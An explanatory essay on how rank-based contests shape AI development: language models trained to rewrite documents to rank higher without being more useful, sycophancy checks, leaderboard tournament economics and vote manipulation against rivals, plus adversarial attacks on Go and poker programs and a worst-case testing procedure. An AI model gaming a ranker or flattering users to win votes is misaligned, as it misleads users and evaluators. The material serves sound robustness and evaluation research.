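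In a controlled experiment on rank in web search, Mordo, Dekel and colleagues (2025, *RLRF*) trained small language models to rewrite short documents so that they would rank higher for a given query. In one version, a model rewrites a document several times and a search algorithm ranks the results. In another, copies of the model compete over several rounds, revising their documents in response to each ranking. Both versions train the model to be more likely to write documents like the top-ranked one and less likely to write documents like the bottom-ranked one. The model has no access to the algorithm's scores or inner workings.

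The researchers used 450 queries for training and 50 for testing. The trained models consistently outranked models that had only received instructions, and their advantage carried over to search algorithms they hadn't trained on. A model can therefore learn what a ranking system places highly from order alone. Human assessors had already judged every starting document highly relevant, so a higher rank needn't mean a more useful document. An algorithm ranked the documents, so the experiment doesn't show that competing for human votes leads to flattery.

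A developer can check for flattery before release by asking each variant the same factual questions twice, once neutrally and once with the user stating a wrong answer, and counting how often the variant switches to the user's answer. If the variants that switch more often also get more votes, voters are favouring flattery.

### What first place is worth

The value of first place also affects how hard developers try to extend a lead. *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* (Edward Lazear and Sherwin Rosen, 1981) set out a standard economic model of this kind of contest. Two workers each choose how much to produce, and luck raises or lowers the result. The one with the higher output gets a prize W₁ and the other gets W₂, and, as on a leaderboard, the size of the win doesn't matter.

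Each worker keeps increasing output until one more unit costs as much as it adds to the expected prize:

(W₁ − W₂) · g(d) = C′(μ)

On the left, *d* is how far ahead the worker is before luck is counted, and g(d) is how much one more unit raises the chance of winning. On the right, C′(μ) is the cost of one more unit when the worker is already producing μ. Effort depends only on the difference between the prizes, so raising both by the same amount doesn't change it. Lazear and Rosen showed that if workers don't mind risk, an employer who sets the right difference can get the same effort as one who pays for each unit produced.

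When luck follows a normal distribution, g(d) shrinks as one side pulls ahead, much as P(1 − P) does in training against a fixed opponent. Suppose first place on a leaderboard is worth $100 million more than second. The table shows how much one more rating point is then worth to the leader. In the middle column, the only uncertainty is voting luck, which gives the gap a standard deviation of 15 points. In the last column, the leader also doesn't know how strong the rival's next model will be, which raises the standard deviation to 50 points.

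| Expected lead | Value of one more point, rival's strength known | Value of one more point, rival's strength uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $2.7 million | $0.8 million |
| 15 | $1.6 million | $0.8 million |
| 30 | $0.4 million | $0.7 million |
| 45 | $0.03 million | $0.5 million |

If the leader knows exactly what it has to beat, it has little reason to go more than about 30 points ahead. If it is unsure what its rivals will release, a larger lead helps protect it from being overtaken. Secrecy among developers could therefore produce larger leads, even though it weakens the incentive in a close race.

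The formula is symmetrical, so a large gap reduces the runner-up's incentive as much as the leader's. Both may try less hard, and the gap may persist because catching up isn't worth the effort. Lazear and Rosen considered using handicaps to restore the incentive, as in a training match between unequal players.

Unlike this contest, AI development has many competitors and no final round, and customers pay for quality as well as rank. A developer that is already first may keep improving its model because a better model sells more or costs less to run. The contest model describes only the part of the developer's incentive that comes from rank.

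### Harming a rival instead

In a contest decided by rank, lowering the rival's result by one point helps a contestant as much as raising their own by one point. If harming the rival is easier, a contestant who cares only about winning will do that. Lazear developed this argument in *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics* (1989) and concluded that employers may want smaller pay differences when workers can sabotage each other. Paying workers for each unit they produce creates no such incentive, because a colleague's failure doesn't raise anyone else's pay.

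On a voting platform, the equivalent would be to identify a rival's anonymous answers and vote against them. *The Leaderboard Illusion* cites other researchers' evidence that attackers can do this with few resources, and notes that the platform has defences such as limits on votes from one internet address. It doesn't investigate whether any developer has tried. Voting this way could give a model a lead on the leaderboard without improving the model.

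Private testing can also make rivals' scores less precise, even if no one intends to harm them. The platform shows new models to voters more often, and private variants count as new. When one developer enters many variants, fewer votes are left for other developers' public models.

### How long leads have lasted

Models have sometimes held first place on Chatbot Arena for less than a week. *The Leaderboard Illusion* describes how a Google Gemini model took first place on 14 November 2024 and lost it to an OpenAI model on 20 November. Another Gemini model took first place the next day. On 4 March 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok-3 both reached the top on the same day. The researchers think these rapid changes suggest that developers were testing several variants at once, because building a new model takes longer than a day.

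Many of these leads may have been too small to measure. Yang and Chen found in their voting data that most gaps between neighbouring models near the top were between 0.04 and 1.4 standard errors, below the usual threshold for statistical significance. The gap between first and second was larger, at 2.47 standard errors, but those were two versions of the same developer's model, and the gap would not be significant after correcting for 27 independent variants.

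The tournament model predicts small gaps and short leads when developers know what they have to beat, but these results have other explanations too. Developers hire from the same pool of researchers, read the same papers and buy similar chips, so they may improve together whatever the ranking rewards. A developer can also hold a model back until it scores just above the current leader, which makes the gap small at release. If voters can no longer tell which of two good answers is better, the gap in votes will shrink even if one model is much more capable.

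Small gaps can arise even without competition. If ten developers' models differed at random, with a standard deviation of 30 rating points, the best would lead the second-best by only about 16 points on average. With more developers, the expected gap shrinks because more models are likely to fall near the top.

Comparing leads over time is harder still, because the requests change. English requests on Chatbot Arena fell from over 80% of the total in April 2023 to nearly half by January 2025. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that the platform had almost entirely stopped showing 205 of its 243 public models to voters, so those models' scores reflect older requests. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, retiring one model before the mix of tasks changed altered the order of the others. A model's lead over a retired rival may therefore partly reflect changes in what people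 ask.

The researchers also found that developers with more models on the platform tend to have higher top scores. This could be because testing more models raises the top score, or because a company with more money can both build better models and enter more of them. A rule change that affected only some developers would provide better evidence. If the platform limited private testing to three variants, for example, researchers could check whether the leads of developers that had tested the most variants shrank compared with those of developers that had never tested more than three.

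## Testing the leader against opponents trained to beat it

A system can top a leaderboard, or beat every rival in its pool, and still lose to a new opponent, because a weakness that no current rival exploits does not affect its results. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) warns that tests against fixed opponents can favour brittle programs that exploit those opponents' particular flaws but are themselves exploitable. To find such weaknesses, researchers freeze the leading system and train an opponent specifically to beat it.

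### Measuring the worst case

Exploitability is how much a best-responding opponent can gain against a fixed strategy, relative to optimal play. In an example game with three strategies, Strong beats Average 80% of the time, Average always beats Trick, and Trick beats Strong 90% of the time. The table shows each strategy's score, the share of games it wins minus the share it loses.

| Strategy | Against Strong | Against Average | Against Trick | Exploitability |
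|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0 | +0.6 | −0.8 | 0.8 |
| Average | −0.6 | 0 | +1.0 | 0.6 |
| Trick | +0.8 | −1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Random mix of the three, in the ratio 5:4:3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both players have the same options, so optimal play scores zero on average. A strategy's exploitability is therefore the size of its worst loss. Strong is more exploitable than Average, even though Strong beats Average in four out of five games. The mix in the last row is the game's Nash equilibrium.

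If 99 of Strong's 100 opponents play Average and one plays Trick, Strong wins 79.3% of its games instead of 80%. This drop barely changes its rating or training reward.

In many games the first and second players have different chances. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, therefore average over the two roles:

exploitability = ½ · [max J(a, π₂) − min J(π₁, b)]

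J is the first player's average score, and π₁ and π₂ are the strategies the system uses when it moves first and second. The maximum is over every possible first player *a*, and the minimum is over every possible second player *b*. The result is the average score of a perfect attacker that plays each role half the time.

### What self-play guarantees

Some forms of self-play provably reach an unexploitable strategy in two-player zero-sum games. One is fictitious self-play (or fictitious play), which trains a learner against all its past versions. Another is counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), a standard method for poker, which repeatedly shifts each decision towards the actions that would have done better.

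These guarantees apply to the average strategy over the whole run, not to the latest version. In rock-paper-scissors, each version that fictitious play produces may always make the same move, so some opponent can beat it every round. Only a player who picks one of the versions at random approaches the safe strategy of playing each move a third of the time. A developer who releases the final checkpoint loses the guarantees. Rudolph and colleagues note that simple self-play, which doesn't average over versions, can end up as exploitable as possible.

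Fictitious play also needs an exact best response at every step. In a large game, finding one is a reinforcement learning problem in itself, and the algorithm usually finds only an approximate one. Newer methods can converge without averaging by penalising the system for moving too far from a reference strategy. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a proof that such training gets close to an equilibrium in time polynomial in the number of states. Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ positions, so even a training time proportional to that number would be impossibly long.

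A perfect Go player wouldn't need to randomize its moves, but it is hard to cover enough positions in training. A program learns from the positions its own games reach, and it can badly misjudge other positions without losing any training games. *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) proposes starting some games from chosen positions to fix this. Doing so lowered exploitability in games that are hard to explore, but in games with hidden information it could also move the learned strategy away from equilibrium.

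A convergence proof isn't a reliable guide to which method works best in practice. Rudolph and colleagues did over 7,000 training runs on five games small enough to calculate exploitability exactly, such as a version of tic-tac-toe in which players can't see each other's marks. Methods based on fictitious play and CFR did no better than general-purpose reinforcement learning with well-chosen settings. Rudolph and colleagues suspect that earlier studies tuned the general-purpose methods badly, partly because those studies relied on head-to-head results.

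### The attack on KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, looked for weaknesses in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They froze one version so it couldn't adapt to the attacker. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its parameters.

The attacker started from random parameters and trained on games against KataGo, learning only from its own moves. A self-play program looks ahead as if its opponent would choose moves the same way it does. The attacker's search instead used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

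The researchers first trained the attacker against early, weaker KataGo checkpoints so that it had a chance of winning, and moved on to stronger ones as its win rate rose. They then gradually gave KataGo more search. Like KataGo, the attacker learned to predict who would own each point, so it could learn even from games it lost.

The first attacker won by tricking KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the computer scoring rules. It won 99.9% of its games against a version of KataGo that played without search, and its training used 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing until it was safe, and the attacker lost all 1,000 test games.

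The researchers repeated the attack against the patched version of KataGo. The second attacker's training took the equivalent of 2,223 days on one graphics chip, or about 14% of the computing time used to train KataGo. It learned to lure KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then to surround the ring and capture it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

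The table shows the second attacker's results against unpatched KataGo. A visit is one step of KataGo's search, so more visits mean a longer search.

| KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

At 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Ten million visits take over an hour per move, even on high-end consumer hardware. The last two win rates have margins of error of more than 10 percentage points, so the difference between them could be due to chance, but the overall fall from 97% is real. More search makes KataGo harder to beat but does not remove the weakness.

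The attacker plays Go badly. It beats KataGo but loses to most amateurs, who lose to professionals, who lose to KataGo. This cycle is hard to reconcile with the spinning-top hypothesis of Czarnecki and colleagues, which suggests that few cycles should involve a player as strong as KataGo.

Other programs share the weakness. Without further training, the attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned to copy the attack by studying the attacker's games. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and also won after giving it a nine-stone handicap. Other people have since used ring attacks against several programs, including SAI.

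KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals used it. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before, despite years of ordinary games. A person could learn to exploit one of them by studying the attacker's games.

### Defences and new attackers

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began seeding 0.08% of its self-play games with positions where a ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against the latest network, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. But after training for another 1,155 chip-days, the attacker won 47% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

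Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences by training new attackers against each:

- **Training on attack positions.** They attacked KataGo networks from December 2023 and May 2024, which had more than twice as much of this training as the May 2023 network. The developer had also added positions from newer attacks before the second of these networks.
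- **Repeated attack and defence.** They trained KataGo against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo, for nine rounds. The defender played 18% of its games against the attacker and the rest against itself, so that it wouldn't forget how to play normally.
- **A different kind of network.** KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods and might therefore fail to recognise a large ring. The researchers trained a new program with a vision transformer, which can directly relate distant points. It reached the level of top human players with enough search.

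| Defence | New attacker's method | KataGo-style program's visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack positions, December 2023 | Makes KataGo give away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Attack positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Attack positions, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds, attacker from the last round | Ring | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds, separately trained attacker | Ring | 512 | 81% |
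| Nine rounds, separately trained attacker | Ring | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

None of the defences withstood new attackers, although they made some attacks harder. After nine rounds, the defender beat all eight earlier attackers. A separately trained attacker usually beat it at 512 visits, but not at 4,096, using less than 5% as much computing power as the defender. The last-round attacker did better at high visit counts and used 26% as much computing power as the defender. The defender's total includes KataGo's original training.

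Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attacker took little computation. In their nine-round experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as training against them. They suggest that training on a large enough variety of attacks might eventually work. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a search method that uses less computation. Without training an attacker, it looks for a varied set of situations where a program plays badly. These situations could be useful for training, but a tester would still have to check that an opponent can bring them about.

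Because the transformer had the same weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play may be the cause. A program that plays only against itself evaluates positions the same way its opponent does, so it may never explore the positions that would expose their shared mistake. Training in a league, as AlphaStar did, might help.

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) suggests that self-play isn't the whole explanation. A convolutional network trained on a million games between strong human players had an estimated 70% chance of falling for the ring attack in 24 positions from the original attacker's games. Mixing transformer layers into the network reduced this to 24% and also made it a stronger player. The result is promising, but the test used an existing attack, and the nine-round defender also handled old attacks well before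 losing to a new one.

### Poker programs that lose more than folding would

Poker programs had similar hidden weaknesses, and researchers found them without training an attacker. Heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em is a two-player game with more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, too many to compute an exact best response. Researchers measure results per game in thousandths of a big blind, the larger of two forced bets. A player who folds every hand loses 1,000 as the big blind and 500 as the small blind, or 750 on average. Professionals consider a win rate of 50 sizable.

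The best programs in the annual computer poker competition solved a simplified game, which grouped similar hands together and allowed only a few bet sizes. During play, they matched each real situation to the most similar one in the simplified game. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Eqilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, tested four such programs with a method called local best response. The method has access to a program's strategy but not its cards. After each of the program's actions, it updates the probability of every hand the program could hold. It then picks the action with the highest expected winnings, assuming that nobody bets again.

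Suppose the pot contains 10 chips, there is no bet to match, and the method has a 50% chance of winning. Checking, or passing without a bet, is worth 5 chips. If a 10-chip bet makes the program fold 40% of the time, and the chance of winning is still 50% when it doesn't fold, the bet is worth

0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × 10) = 7 chips

The method bets against the program using only legal poker moves, so its average winnings can't be higher than those of a true best response. Those winnings are therefore a lower bound on the program's exploitability.

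The table shows these winnings in thousandths of a big blind per game. The last two rows come from *DeepStack*, in which Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017) applied the same test to their own program.

| Program | Winnings when only folding and calling | Highest winnings in any setting tested |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 1,048 | 5,062 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 721 | 4,789 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 522 | 4,020 |
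| Act1 2016 | 407 | 3,302 |
| A player who always folds | 250 | 750 |
| DeepStack | −428 | −383 |

Every competition program lost at least four times as much to the method as a player who always folds. Even when the method made no bets, it won more from the programs than from that player. The player lost only 250 in that case, because there was often no bet to fold to.

Nothing in the competition results suggested losses this large. The top three programs in 2016 finished within 24 thousandths of a big blind of one another in their matches. Slumbot came second and beat Act1 head to head, yet local best response won about 700 thousandths more per game from Slumbot than from Act1. The measured losses are lower limits, so Act1 could have a worse weakness that the method missed. Lisý and Bowling didn't test the winner, Baby Tartanian8, though they expected it to be highly exploitable too.

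At each decision, DeepStack calculates a new strategy for the actual cards and bets, so it doesn't need to match real situations to simplified ones. It uses CFR to look a few actions ahead and neural networks to estimate what happens after that. Over 44,852 games against 33 professional players, it won by an average of 486 thousandths of a big blind per game, after an adjustment for luck. It also beat local best response, a method that searches for ways to exploit a strategy, in every setting tested.

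Moravčík and colleagues also proved a limit on the exploitability of this approach:

exploitability < k₁ε + k₂/√T

Here ε is the maximum error in the networks' estimates, *T* is the number of CFR steps per decision, and k₁ and k₂ are constants that depend on the game. Halving the second term takes four times as many steps. But the guarantee doesn't cover the version that played the professionals, because that version considered only a few bet sizes so that it could play at human speed.

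Local best response can also miss weaknesses. Lisý and Bowling tried it on a program that didn't group hands, using only bet sizes the program had prepared for. The method lost 536 per game, although a true best response would have won 90. Local best response's failure against DeepStack is good evidence that DeepStack lacks the competition programs' flaws, but a trained attacker would be a much harder test. Moravčík and colleagues say their results don't prove DeepStack flawless.

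### When a rare weakness matters

Most KataGo users will never run into a ring attack by accident, and the program is still an excellent training partner and analysis tool. Similarly, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) point out in *Approximate Exploitability* that a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play is better than a program that always resigns, yet both are as exploitable as possible. They suggest also measuring how hard a program is to exploit, for example by how much training an attacker needs. In their tests on a Go program, attackers took much longer to succeed when the program had more time to search.

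The weight to put on the worst case depends on how often it will happen. Suppose a program beats ordinary opponents 95% of the time and attackers 5% of the time. If one opponent in 1,000 is an attacker, the program's overall win rate is still 94.9%. If one in ten is, it falls to 86%, and if half are, it falls to 50%.

These shares can change quickly, because people copy attacks that work. Average strength is a reasonable guide for a practice partner, whose users have little to gain from an attack, but a poor one for a system such as an automated trading program, whose opponents can study it and profit from its mistakes. Developers of such systems should look for attacks before opponents do.

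### A worst-case test

The Go and poker studies suggest the following procedure:

1. **Freeze the system.** Use the version, search budget and settings that real opponents will face. Keep earlier checkpoints, which make easier training opponents for the attacker.
2. **Set the attackers' access and budget in advance.** State whether they can run the system's network or only play against it. Express the budget as a share of the system's own training computation, such as 1%, 5% and 15%.
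3. **Check that the attack method works.** Try it first on a version with a known weakness. Timbers and colleagues' attacker beat an early version of a chess program but failed against later ones, probably because it never won and so had nothing to learn from. Those later versions weren't necessarily robust, since the program's network without search couldn't beat even the weakest setting of Stockfish.
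4. **Use more than one method.** Against a poker player that acted at random, Timbers and colleagues' trained attacker found 99% of the possible gain and local best response found 65%. Against a player that always called, the trained attacker found 69% and local best response 99%.
5. **Report win rate against computation.** Give results for several budgets and several amounts of search. For the nine-round Go defence, reporting only the 4% win rate at 4,096 visits would hide the 81% at 512. Choose the best attacker checkpoint with one set of games and measure its win rate with another, to avoid selection bias.
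6. **Find out how the attacker wins.** Have it play weaker opponents too. If they beat it, it has found a specific weakness. If it beats everyone, it may simply be a stronger player. Also ask an expert to try to copy the attack, and check whether a person in the system's place would avoid the mistake.
7. **Retrain the system and attack again.** Make sure that the retrained system hasn't lost strength against ordinary opponents. Then continue training the old attacker against it, and train a new attacker that played no part in the defence. Report both results, because success against the old attacker alone is easy to achieve.

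If every attacker fails, the developer should report the attackers' training budget and methods along with the result. An attacker that wins none of 50 games probably has a true win rate below 6%, but an attacker with twice the training might do much better.
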